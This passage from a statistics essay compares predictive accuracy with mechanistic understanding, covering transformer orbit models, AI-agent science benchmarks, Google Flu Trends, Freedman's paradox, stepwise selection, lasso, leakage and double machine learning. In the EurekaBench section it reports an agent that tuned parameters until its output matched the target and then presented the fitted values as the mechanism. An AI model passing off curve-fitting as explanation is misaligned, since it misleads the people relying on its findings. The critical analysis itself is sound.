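Held-out data often come from the same conditions as the training data, as the 6,000 peas did. Testing on them shows when a model has fitted noise, but not when it has the wrong mechanism and still predicts well under those conditions. Cox considers prediction in new contexts the best test of a theory, and it is harder to pass.

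### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned an orbit into a sequence of symbols. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

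To find out what such a network has learned, the team devised an inductive bias probe, which tests how the network extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. Their simplest test case is a walker who starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and repeatedly steps right, steps left or stays put. Only the current position, called the state, affects which steps are possible next. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

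After training a network to predict the walker's next step, the researchers label each of the five positions 0 or 1 at random. They train a copy of the network further on a small set of sequences with these labels, then use it to label new sequences. They repeat this for 100 data sets, with a fresh copy each time. If the network has learned to organise sequences by position, its copies should give "right" and "right, right, left", which end at the same position, the same label for nearly every data set. They should also distinguish sequences that end in different positions. The probe scores each tendency separately, with 1 for perfect and 0 for uninformative.

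The transformer's top prediction was always a possible step, but it scored only 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. The team also trained a transformer on 20 million games of Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. It nearly always predicted legal moves, yet its scores of 0.70 and 0.62 were no better than those of a network without this training. Copies of the Othello transformer were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both, since predicting a legal next move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

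The network could still have learned something about the board despite its low score. When the team trained it further to judge which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that had not seen the games.

For orbits, the state consists of the two masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the output was a weighted sum of these quantities, and trained a copy of the orbit network on each. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

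The team then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet and used PySR to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. PySR returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems:

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
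| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The network probably doesn't compute any of these formulas. PySR returns its best formula even when no short formula fits the predictions, and the user had allowed sines and cosines. The formulas also differed between samples, which is better evidence that the network was not applying a single law. When the team instead predicted forces from the true states by averaging the most similar known cases, PySR found Newton's law in all five samples.

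That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, which had to infer the masses from the orbits. This is almost impossible for a light planet, since a planet twice as heavy follows practically the same path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to be worked out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it again did poorly on the probe, and the formula for its forces was F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

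### An ellipse is enough

Kepler could predict orbits without a theory of force because planets follow ellipses, and anyone who has seen enough of an ellipse can work out the rest. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a transformer can predict orbits in much the same way, and that its design determines whether it also learns about forces.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the earlier failure to the 7,000 bins. Training begins with no relation between the bins, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the coordinates from its internal representation of the bins, points on a circle came out as a blurred cloud. Because the network didn't represent distances accurately, it was unlikely to learn a law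 that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on plain coordinates and added noise during training to make them less sensitive to their own small errors. These networks predicted orbits better than networks with bins. What they learned about the process depended on how many earlier positions they were given.

In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

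next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

For example, a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration towards the star 1. In one time step of 0.2, it goes from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without the last term, the formula puts it next at (1.020, 0.199), on a straight line through the first two positions. The last term subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. A network that is given only two positions has to compute this term itself, so it has to learn how force depends on position.

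The researchers then tested how well a weighted sum of the network's internal activity could reproduce the force or the shape of the ellipse:

| Quantity | R² when the network sees 2 positions | R² when the network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions also predicted the orbits more accurately. Fitting an ellipse to many points averages out their errors, while calculating a velocity from two points magnifies them. If each coordinate is off by about 0.01, the velocity calculated from two readings taken 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.07. Choosing between the networks by predictive accuracy would therefore favour the one that uses Kepler's geometry over the one that uses Newton's force.

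The ranking could reverse after an intervention. Suppose a spacecraft on the circular orbit fires its engine and speeds up by 10%. By Newton's laws, its new orbit reaches a distance of 1.53. A predictor that continues the ellipse through its earlier positions will keep it at a distance of 1. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would predict such unfamiliar cases better.

Liu and colleagues' result weakens the case that transformers can't learn mechanics, but their task was easier. Every simulated planet orbited the same star, so the force depended only on position, whereas the stars in the earlier study had different masses. Liu and colleagues also had to know in advance to look for force, and finding a quantity in a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it. They had supplied some physics by limiting the network to two positions, though far less than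 Newton's law. Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered the law of gravity from a neural network, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### Correct laws with wrong mechanisms

MechBench, a benchmark from the Tsinghua group that developed SRHarness, tests whether AI agents can also get from a law to its mechanism. According to 机器之心, its 512 problems use known mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science that the group altered so that agents could not simply recite them. From observations and some background, an agent must find both the observable law and the hidden mechanism that produces it. The benchmark then uses the submitted mechanism to calculate internal quantities that the law does not determine. The group removed problems for which it found another plausible mechanism that would produce the same observations, so non-identifiability should not explain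 most failures.

On a core set of 80 problems, the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found 35% of the laws but only 13.75% of the mechanisms. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, it found 72.5% and 47.5%. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Law and mechanism both correct | 10 | 33 |
| Only the law correct | 18 | 25 |
| Only the mechanism correct | 1 | 5 |
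| Neither correct | 51 | 17 |

With GPT-6 Astra, the agent found the correct mechanism more often when it also found the correct law (57% of problems) than when it didn't (23%). Some of this difference may arise because problems with easy laws also tend to have easy mechanisms. But knowing the law often wasn't enough to identify the mechanism. When the group gave the agent with GPT-5.6 Sol the correct law, the agent still found only 45% of the mechanisms in the core set.

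*SysBio-SR* (2026), a benchmark of 198 simulated biological systems, likewise found that methods could accurately predict how a system changes over time without recovering its reactions. It provides only one training run per system, which may cover too few conditions to distinguish rival mechanisms.

### Testing a hypothesis by its consequences

Recovering exact equations is a demanding standard. A biologist may understand a mechanism well enough to say that a drug will stop working once a receptor is saturated, without being able to write the equation. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechHypoBench, a benchmark for explanations in words. It combines mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields with the measured conditions in 150 real data sets. The mechanisms generate the outcomes, with some added noise, so the correct answer is known even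 though the conditions have the irregularities of real data.

An agent analyses part of the data and writes a hypothesis. A separate language model receives only this hypothesis and descriptions of two conditions that differ in one respect, such as the concentration of a reactant. It estimates whether the hypothesis implies that the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same. The benchmark compares the model's most probable answer with the true direction of change.

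| Text given to the language model | Correct, easy tasks | Correct, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypotheses from the best agent | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

An agent's verbal hypothesis is most fairly compared with a verbal description of the true mechanism, because the language model sometimes misinterprets even a correct description. Hypotheses from the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 23 points below the true description on easy tasks and 32 points below it on hard ones. In hard tasks, a factor's effect depends more on the other conditions, so studying one factor at a time often gives the wrong direction for its effect.

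Several other agents scored lower on hard tasks than a mismatched hypothesis did, partly because many runs produced no valid output, and Xie and colleagues scored these as if there were no hypothesis. Agents also overlooked patterns in the data. When the team gave two agents summaries of how the outcome varied with the conditions, those two agents' scores on 40 tasks rose by 10 points.

### EurekaBench: similar accuracy, fewer insights

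*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) compares agents with human scientists on 26 research problems in fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. In one problem, an agent must explain how Antarctic ice shelves flow. It gets puzzling initial observations, a simulator or similar environment for experiments, and four hours. It then submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions and a record of its experiments.

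The benchmark scores three things. The program's predictions on held-out data receive an average score between 0 and 100%. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether the mechanism respects basic scientific constraints. They also go through 306 questions written with experts, such as whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. A mechanism gets credit for an insight only if the judge can show how the insight follows from it. The judges may run further experiments but may not change the mechanism.

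| Agent or reference | Predictive accuracy | Insights | Problems with a violated constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
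| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra predicted equally well, but their mechanisms supported very different numbers of insights. The human solutions had almost the same accuracy and supported far more insights than either. Across the seven agents, accuracy and number of insights correlate at about 0.64, so Breiman's rule of thumb may have some value here, but with only seven agents the correlation could be due to chance.

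Experts who read the agents' records found reasons for the gap. In a problem about how worms zigzag towards food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between neurons until the output matched the target, then presented those values as the mechanism. Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that one of its results on a fusion reactor might be a numerical artefact, but didn't run the experiment that would have settled the question.

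The comparison with people has weaknesses. The human solutions represent the current state of published research, which had no four-hour limit. Many of the questions are based on insights from that research, so an agent that found something equally interesting but different would get no credit for it. When the team gave Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance on two problems, the contribution of insights to its score rose by 32.5 and 15.8 percentage points. Part of its deficit therefore came from choosing what to investigate, although a scientist studying a new phenomenon doesn't have the questions in advance either.

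The AI judges probably overrate the agents. Geng and colleagues report that the experts thought some judgements were too generous. A judge with a simulator can also work out consequences the agent never considered. The judges credited Claude Fable 5.1 with 42.4% of the insights when they had the simulator, but only 22.7% without it.

### Models that differ only outside the test

D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They found examples in computer vision, language processing, medical imaging, health records and genomics. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* adds that a model's behaviour in use can vary even between training runs.

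This is the Rashomon effect. Developers treat the models as interchangeable because their test scores are equal, and discover how the models differ only after a distribution shift.

An epidemic shows how large those differences can be. In a standard model, the number of infected people initially grows at a daily rate of β − γ, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate of recovery. A model with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 and a model with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.4 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the first weeks equally well, including any days held out from those weeks. But the first predicts that about 94% of the population will eventually catch the disease, and the second about 58%. Doctors could distinguish them early by measuring how long patients stay infectious, since the first model implies an average of 10 days and the second 2.5.

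### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a predictor that failed when conditions changed. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common search queries with figures on flu-like illness from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and combined the 45 queries that matched best. In the 2007–08 season, the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's regional figures and were available one to two weeks earlier.

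Even then, the model was predicting a proxy for influenza. Many people with a fever and a cough don't have the disease. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* found that over five seasons the estimates correlated at only 0.72 with the share of laboratory tests positive for influenza.

The errors came when the relation between searches and illness changed. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the model missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and put the 2012–13 peak three weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that at one point that winter, the model estimated more than double the CDC's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. News coverage is one likely explanation. If one in ten sick people normally searches for flu symptoms, and alarming news raises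 this to two in ten, the estimate doubles with no increase in illness. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues argue that Google could have largely corrected the model by using the CDC's own recent reports. This would not have required a theory of why people search, which fits Cox's concession about black boxes in short-term forecasting.

### When accuracy is evidence for a mechanism

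Accurate prediction is evidence for a mechanism if serious rival explanations would probably have failed the same test. Neptune's discovery met this condition, because without Newton's theory there was no reason to expect a planet at that position. Predicting another random sample of ordinary orbits, however accurately, is not evidence for Newton's force over Kepler's ellipse, because the ellipse would predict them too.

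A prediction is also weak evidence if the analyst could have adjusted the model to fit any result. The agent that tuned its simulated worm could probably have matched the target with many different wiring diagrams, so the match is weak evidence about the real one. By contrast, Kepler's law had no constant left to adjust when astronomers applied it to Uranus.

Bayes' rule can compare only the explanations someone has thought of. Newton's theory of gravity had passed tests for well over a century when Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the theory predicts. The discrepancy, about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century, remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory in 1915. Newton's predictions are still good enough for most spacecraft. A successful test therefore supports a mechanism within the range and precision of that test.

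Low accuracy doesn't show that a mechanism is wrong. Even if process A is true, exercise explains only 36% of the variation in people's mood.

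## What happens to conclusions when the data choose the model?

Significance tests assume that the analyst chose the question before looking at the data. If a variable has no effect, a test at the 5% level will still be significant in 5% of samples. An analyst who runs 20 independent tests on such variables has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false finding. If the analyst then reports only the significant variable, with a p-value of 0.03, readers will take it for much stronger evidence than it is.

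The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value then has to be below 0.25%, so an estimate has to be 3.0 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0. But the analyst has to know how many tests there were. Twenty candidate variables allow about a million different regressions, and which of them a search program tries depends on the data.

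People also search informally, by trying different samples and specifications. *The Road to False Positives* re-examined published findings from a randomised experiment, a design that might seem to leave little room for such choices. None of the findings held up, and even when the reanalysis followed each paper's reported methods as closely as possible, it mostly found no effect.

### Freedman's regression on noise

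In 1983, the statistician David Freedman showed how badly a search for predictors can mislead when no variable is related to the outcome. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, called the last column the outcome, and regressed it on the other 50. He then kept the variables with p-values below 25% and ran a second regression on only those, using the same 100 rows.

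| | First regression | Second regression |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 50 | 15 |
| R² | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.53 | 0.0005 |
| Variables significant at 25% | 15 | 14 |
| Variables significant at 5% | 1 | 6 |

The first regression is harmless if one reads it correctly. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the expected R² for pure noise is the number of variables divided by the number of observations minus one, here 50/99. The overall F test allows for this. It compares the variation explained per variable with the variation left over:

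F = (R²/k) / [(1 − R²)/(n − k − 1)],

where k is the number of variables and n the number of observations. For the first regression this is (0.50/50)/(0.50/49), or 0.98, and noise gives about 1 on average. For the second it is (0.36/15)/(0.64/84), or 3.15. The second test is wrong because it treats the 15 variables as if Freedman had picked them in advance, when he had picked them for their correlation with this outcome in these rows.

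Freedman ran the experiment ten times. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeats it 1,000 times and finds that the average p-value of the whole regression falls from 0.50 to 0.011. Raftery (1995), in *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research*, ran it once and kept 21 variables, 14 of which were significant at 5% in the second regression. The usual checks for outliers, curved relations and unequal variances revealed no problem, as expected, since the noise was normal and independent.

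Freedman's table had only two rows per variable, and more rows would have lowered the R². With 10,000 rows, 50 noise variables would explain about 0.5% of the variation. But the second regression would still look highly significant. The squared t-statistic of a noise variable averages 1 without selection, but about 2.9 among the variables that pass the 25% screen. A dozen of these together give a p-value of roughly 0.0005.

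### Stepwise selection

Stepwise selection automates this kind of search. Forward selection starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that improves the fit most, until no remaining variable meets a criterion, such as a p-value below 5%. Backward selection starts with all the variables and removes the weakest, one at a time. A related method, best-subset selection, finds the equation with the smallest squared error for each number of variables.

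With 50 independent noise variables, there is a 92% chance that at least one has a p-value below 5% when tested on its own, so forward selection will usually add at least one. The most significant of the 50 typically has a t-statistic of about 2.5. When Raftery ran stepwise selection on his noise variables, it selected four, all significant at 5% and two of them at 1%.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, measured how stepwise selection affects confidence intervals. They generated 10,000 data sets, each with 40 observations and 20 noise variables, and used a selection threshold of 15%, the default in a widely used program. When a variable was selected, its nominal 95% interval contained the true value of zero only 42% of the time.

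With a threshold of 5%, the figure would be 0%, because a variable is significant at 5% exactly when its 95% interval excludes zero, and zero is the true value for a noise variable. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 15% should give two thirds, because a third of the noise variables that pass it also pass 5%. The remaining shortfall probably comes from a second error. L. S. Freedman (not David), Pee and Midthune (1992) found in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* that stepwise selection also makes the leftover noise look smaller than it is, which shortens the intervals. The problem becomes serious when the number of variables exceeds about a quarter of the number of observations, and in the study by Lukacs and colleagues it was half.

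Selection also exaggerates effects that are real but weak. In another simulation, Lukacs and colleagues gave one variable a true coefficient of 0.05. Its estimate after stepwise selection averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value, because with 40 observations a variable this weak is rarely selected unless chance has inflated its estimate.

Breiman (1992) used the phrase "quiet scandal" for the habit of computing such intervals as if the model had been fixed in advance. Cox agreed with him on this point, and had also warned against automatic selection for other reasons.

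### The lasso

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, selects variables and estimates their coefficients in one step. It chooses the coefficients b that minimise

squared error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …),

where λ sets the price of a large coefficient. If the variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the lasso moves every ordinary coefficient towards zero by the same amount, and sets it to exactly zero if it would otherwise cross. With a shift of 0.2, coefficients of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3 become 0.3, 0 and −0.1. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation.

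The lasso predicts well when many variables are useless, because it gives most of them no weight. *Linear Model and Extensions* compares it with ordinary regression on Boston house prices. On held-out data, the lasso's squared error was only slightly lower, 28.9 against 29.4. After 200 columns of noise were added, the lasso did much better than ordinary regression.

The lasso's coefficients are harder to interpret because shrinking them towards zero biases them, so the usual confidence intervals do not apply. Many analysts therefore refit the selected variables by ordinary regression, but if they use the same data that selected the variables, they repeat Freedman's second step. When several variables are highly correlated, the lasso may also keep one and drop the others for reasons that have little to do with which one matters.

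### Why more data does not remove the problem

The false findings described so far came from variables that selection wrongly kept. Dropping a variable can do just as much harm to the estimates for the remaining variables.

Suppose researchers want the effect of exercise X on mood Y and have measured general health Z. As in process C, exercise and health each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. But health now affects mood only weakly:

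Y = (effect × X) + 0.23Z + noise of variance 1.

With 100 people and both variables in the regression, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.23. The researchers drop health if its coefficient is not significant at the 5% level. Since its true coefficient is only one standard error from zero, they drop it in 83% of samples.

When health is dropped from the model, the exercise coefficient includes part of the effect of health and is too high by 0.9 × 0.23, or 0.21, on average. Its reported standard error also falls to 0.10, so the estimate looks more precise than before even though it is off by about two standard errors. The 95% interval contains the true effect of exercise in 46% of these samples and in about 52% of all samples, including those in which health stays in.

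With 10,000 people, a health coefficient of 0.23 is ten standard errors from zero. The researchers will almost always keep it, and the interval will be correct. But a coefficient of 0.023 is only one standard error from zero, and they are back at 52%. For every sample size, some coefficient causes a problem this large, and the researchers do not know whether theirs is one that does.

Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher developed the general theory in a series of papers from 2003 onwards. They showed that statisticians cannot ignore the selection step, even when the selection rule finds the true model with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. Statisticians had used this guarantee to justify ignoring the step, but it is only pointwise, like the one for the PC algorithm. Leeb and Pötscher also proved that no method can estimate the distribution of an estimate after selection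 accurately for all coefficients at once, however large the sample. Researchers therefore cannot simply bootstrap the whole procedure and trust the resulting interval.

### Leakage between training and test data

Someone who only wants to predict can ignore p-values and look at the error on held-out data. But that error is misleading if information from the test cases has reached the model, a problem called leakage.

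In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman simulated 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 variables that were all noise, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%. They picked the 100 variables most strongly correlated with the class, then used cross-validation to test a simple classifier on those 100. The estimated error averaged 3%.

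The mistake, made deliberately to illustrate the point, was to choose the variables using all 50 cases. Each case that cross-validation left out had therefore already helped decide which variables to use. If the variables are chosen again in each round, using only the training cases, the estimated error returns to about 50%. Breiman made a milder version of this mistake when he chose two variables in the hepatitis data.

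Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected cases of leakage in published research. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, reported that reviewers had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals depend on where people have looked, so they don't show what share of papers have leakage.

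Selecting variables too early is only one way for information to leak. The same patient may appear in both the training and the test data, or a forecasting model may be trained on later data than it is tested on. One of the variables may also be a consequence of the outcome, as when a model "predicts" high blood pressure from a prescription for blood-pressure drugs.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined several studies of civil war prediction that had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression. One study had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than the kind of logistic regression political scientists had used for decades. Efron's first warning was about biased comparisons like this, though here the bias could arise without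 anyone choosing the examples unfairly.

### Hendry's defence of automatic selection

The econometrician David Hendry accepts that careless searches mislead, but argues that well-designed ones work. His general-to-specific method starts from the largest model the analyst considers plausible, with all candidate variables and their past values. The analyst first checks that this model's residuals look like noise and that its coefficients are stable over time. Software then removes insignificant variables step by step. After each removal, it repeats these checks and tests whether the smaller model still explains the data about as well as the general one. If the smaller model fails any of these tests, the software undoes the removal.

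Starting from an adequate general model avoids a problem with forward selection, which starts from a small one. If the small model lacks an important variable, its coefficients are distorted and its noise is inflated, so the search's first decisions are based on bad information.

In *Data mining reconsidered* (1999), Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez tested the method with a design similar to Michael Lovell's. Lovell had tried several search rules on American economic series in 1983 and concluded that they were misleading. Hoover and Perez defined nine processes, some with no explanatory variables and others with one or more, and generated 1,000 artificial data sets from each. They gave the algorithm 40 candidate variables, including all those in the true process. The algorithm followed up to ten search paths, each starting with the removal of a different weak variable, and picked the best-fitting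 of the final models.

When Hoover and Perez set the significance level at 1%, the algorithm returned exactly the true model in most data sets for several of the nine processes. It kept irrelevant variables at a rate close to that level. But it nearly always missed a true variable whose effect was tiny compared with the noise.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. With 40 irrelevant candidates and independent tests at the 5% level, two will survive on average, and the chance that none does is 13%. At the 1% level the average is 0.4 and the chance of none is 67%. (Freedman's 25% screen was an invitation to trouble by comparison.) The stricter level has a cost, which depends on how far the true coefficient is from zero:

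| True coefficient, in standard errors | Kept at the 5% level | Kept at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 28% |
| 3 | 85% | 66% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% |

Hendry uses figures like these to separate the cost of inference from the cost of searching. An economist who knew the true equation, but tested each variable in it, would also lose a variable with a coefficient of two standard errors about half the time. Hendry calls this the cost of inference, and it arises with or without a search. Searching also lets in a few irrelevant variables, and in his simulations this extra cost is usually the smaller of the two.

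The argument is good for the conditions of the simulations, in which the true variables were among the candidates, the relations were linear and stable, there were several times as many observations as variables in the competing models, and the important effects were large. If a common cause is missing from the list, deleting variables in any order cannot recover it, just as SINDy could not return a term missing from its library. An irrelevant variable that survives at the 1% level also still has a confidence interval that excludes its true coefficient of zero. Hendry and Hans-Martin Krolzig have proposed shrinking the selected estimates to correct for this.

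Hendry has also moved closer to Cox's position. An automatic method he published with Søren Johansen in 2015 always keeps the variables that theory requires in the equation and selects only among the others, which is practically what Cox advised for the drug example.

### Splitting the sample

The most direct remedy is to choose the model on one part of the data and compute tests and intervals on the other. Freedman could have screened his 50 variables on some rows and run the second regression on the rest, where the selected variables would have been ordinary noise again. The method works for any kind of selection, including an analyst looking at plots, as long as the second part isn't used in the selection.

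Splitting the data makes estimates less precise. With half the data, standard errors are about 1.4 times as large, so a study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect on the full sample has only a 51% chance on half of it. The model is also chosen using half the data, so it is more likely to leave out something important, and a different random split may produce a different model. Splitting also doesn't correct the bias from a missing variable. In the exercise example, if the researchers drop health after analyzing the first half, the estimate from the second half is still too high.

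### Inference that allows for the selection

Another remedy uses all the data and makes the intervals wide enough to survive any search. Richard Berk, Lawrence Brown and colleagues proposed this in 2013 in *Valid Post-Selection Inference*. They consider every coefficient in every model the analyst could have selected, and find a multiplier K such that, with 95% probability, all of their intervals

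estimate ± K × standard error

are correct at once. Then the selected ones are correct too, and it does not matter how the analyst arrived at them.

For 50 uncorrelated variables, K is about 3.3 instead of 2.0, so the intervals are two thirds wider. With correlated variables, K can be much larger, growing roughly with the square root of the number of variables. The intervals are correct in the sense that they cover the coefficient the selected model would have with unlimited data. In the exercise example with health left out, that coefficient is the true effect plus 0.21, so the method accounts for selection but does not remove the bias from the omitted variable.

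Conditional inference allows only for the selection that actually took place, which gives narrower intervals in some cases. Suppose a researcher reports an estimate only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and gets one that is 2.2 standard errors away. The ordinary p-value is 0.028. If there is no effect, 5% of estimates would be reported, and 2.8% would be at least as extreme as this one. The conditional p-value is the share of reported estimates that are at least this extreme, which is 0.028/0.05, or 0.56. For a conditional p-value of 0.05, the estimate would have to be 3.0 standard errors from zero.

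The same reasoning applies to larger problems if the selection rule can be described mathematically. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) applies it to the case where researchers look at individual coefficients only when the overall F test is significant. Jason Lee and colleagues applied it to the lasso in 2016. The resulting confidence intervals can be very wide when a variable was only just selected, because the data then contain little information beyond the fact that it was selected. Danijel Kivaranovic and Hannes Leeb later proved that the lasso intervals commonly have infinite expected length. The method also fails if the analyst tried something else first and did not include that step in the rule.

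Lukacs and colleagues prefer averaging over many models to selecting one. They fitted all 1,048,576 regressions that 20 variables allow and averaged each coefficient across them, giving more weight to models that fitted well for their size and counting the coefficient as zero where the variable was absent. On pure noise, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time, compared with 42% after stepwise selection. The average estimate of the weak effect was 0.031, below the true 0.05 but much closer to it than 0.168. However, averaging makes no sense if a coefficient means different things in different models, as the effect of exercise does with and without health. Lukacs and colleagues acknowledge this and also advise researchers to limit the models beforehand to scientifically reasonable ones.

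### Double machine learning

A researcher who has one causal question and many background variables can avoid most of these difficulties with double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018. The researcher fixes the question and the list of possible common causes beforehand, then uses flexible learners such as random forests only to remove the influence of those causes.

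Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of exercise X on mood Y, and health Z is a common cause of both. The researcher trains one learner to predict mood from health and another to predict exercise from health, using half of the data. The researcher then subtracts these predictions from the actual values in the other half and regresses the mood residuals on the exercise residuals. The slope is the estimated effect. The researcher repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates, so that all the data are used to estimate the effect.

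In process C, exercise (X) is 0.9Z plus noise, where Z is health, and mood is −0.3X + Z plus noise. Perfect learners would predict exercise as 0.9Z and mood as 0.73Z. Subtracting these predictions leaves a part of exercise that is unrelated to health, and regressing what is left of mood on it gives a slope of −0.3, the true effect.

Real learners make errors, and the method is designed to make these matter less. Compare it with a simpler procedure that estimates health's own contribution to mood (here Z), subtracts it and regresses the rest on exercise:

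| Error of the learners | Simple procedure | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions 10% too small | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Predictions 5% too small | −0.255 | −0.288 |
| None | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Halving the learners' error halves the error of the simple procedure, from 0.09 to 0.045. It cuts the error of double machine learning to about a quarter, from 0.045 to 0.012, because the bias there depends on the product of the two learners' errors. The errors of flexible methods often shrink too slowly as the sample grows for the simple procedure to give valid confidence intervals, but fast enough for double machine learning to do so.

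The second learner also protects against the mistake in the earlier example, where researchers dropped health because it affected mood only weakly. Health strongly predicts exercise, so the exercise learner will include it. If that learner is accurate, the slope is right even when the mood learner omits health. Alexandre Belloni, Chernozhukov and Christian Hansen published a version for the lasso in 2014. It runs the lasso once for the outcome and once for the treatment, and keeps every background variable that either run selects.

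The lasso version assumes that nearly all of the background variables have almost no effect. *Linear regression with many controls of limited explanatory power* (Li and Müller, 2021) offers an alternative for cases where many variables may each matter a little. The researcher instead states an upper limit on how much of the outcome the background variables can explain together.

Double machine learning, a practical form of Pearl's division of labour, also still depends on the same causal assumptions as before. If nobody measured health, the estimate would be 0.6 instead of −0.3 even with two perfect learners. Adding every available column to the background variables can also cause bias, for instance if one of them is a collider, such as membership of a sports club that people join because they exercise or because they are cheerful.

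### Confidence sets of models

Often a researcher has no single question of this kind. A geneticist with 100 patients and 1,000 gene measurements may want to know which few genes are related to a disease. The lasso will return one list. Cox and Battey (2017), in *Large numbers of explanatory variables, a semi-descriptive analysis*, object that other short lists may fit almost as well. They propose reporting all the lists that fit about equally well, just as a confidence interval reports every value compatible with the data.

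With 1,000 variables and 100 patients, an ordinary regression on everything is impossible, so the method first reduces the number of variables.

1. Place the variables at random in a cube of 10 × 10 × 10. Variables already known to matter, such as age, stay outside the cube and go into every regression.
2. Fit a regression to each line of ten variables, along all three directions. This makes 300 regressions, and each variable is in three of them with 27 different companions.
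3. In each regression, mark the two most significant variables. Keep a variable if it was marked at least twice.
4. If many remain, arrange them in a square and repeat along its rows and columns, until there are preferably fewer than 20.
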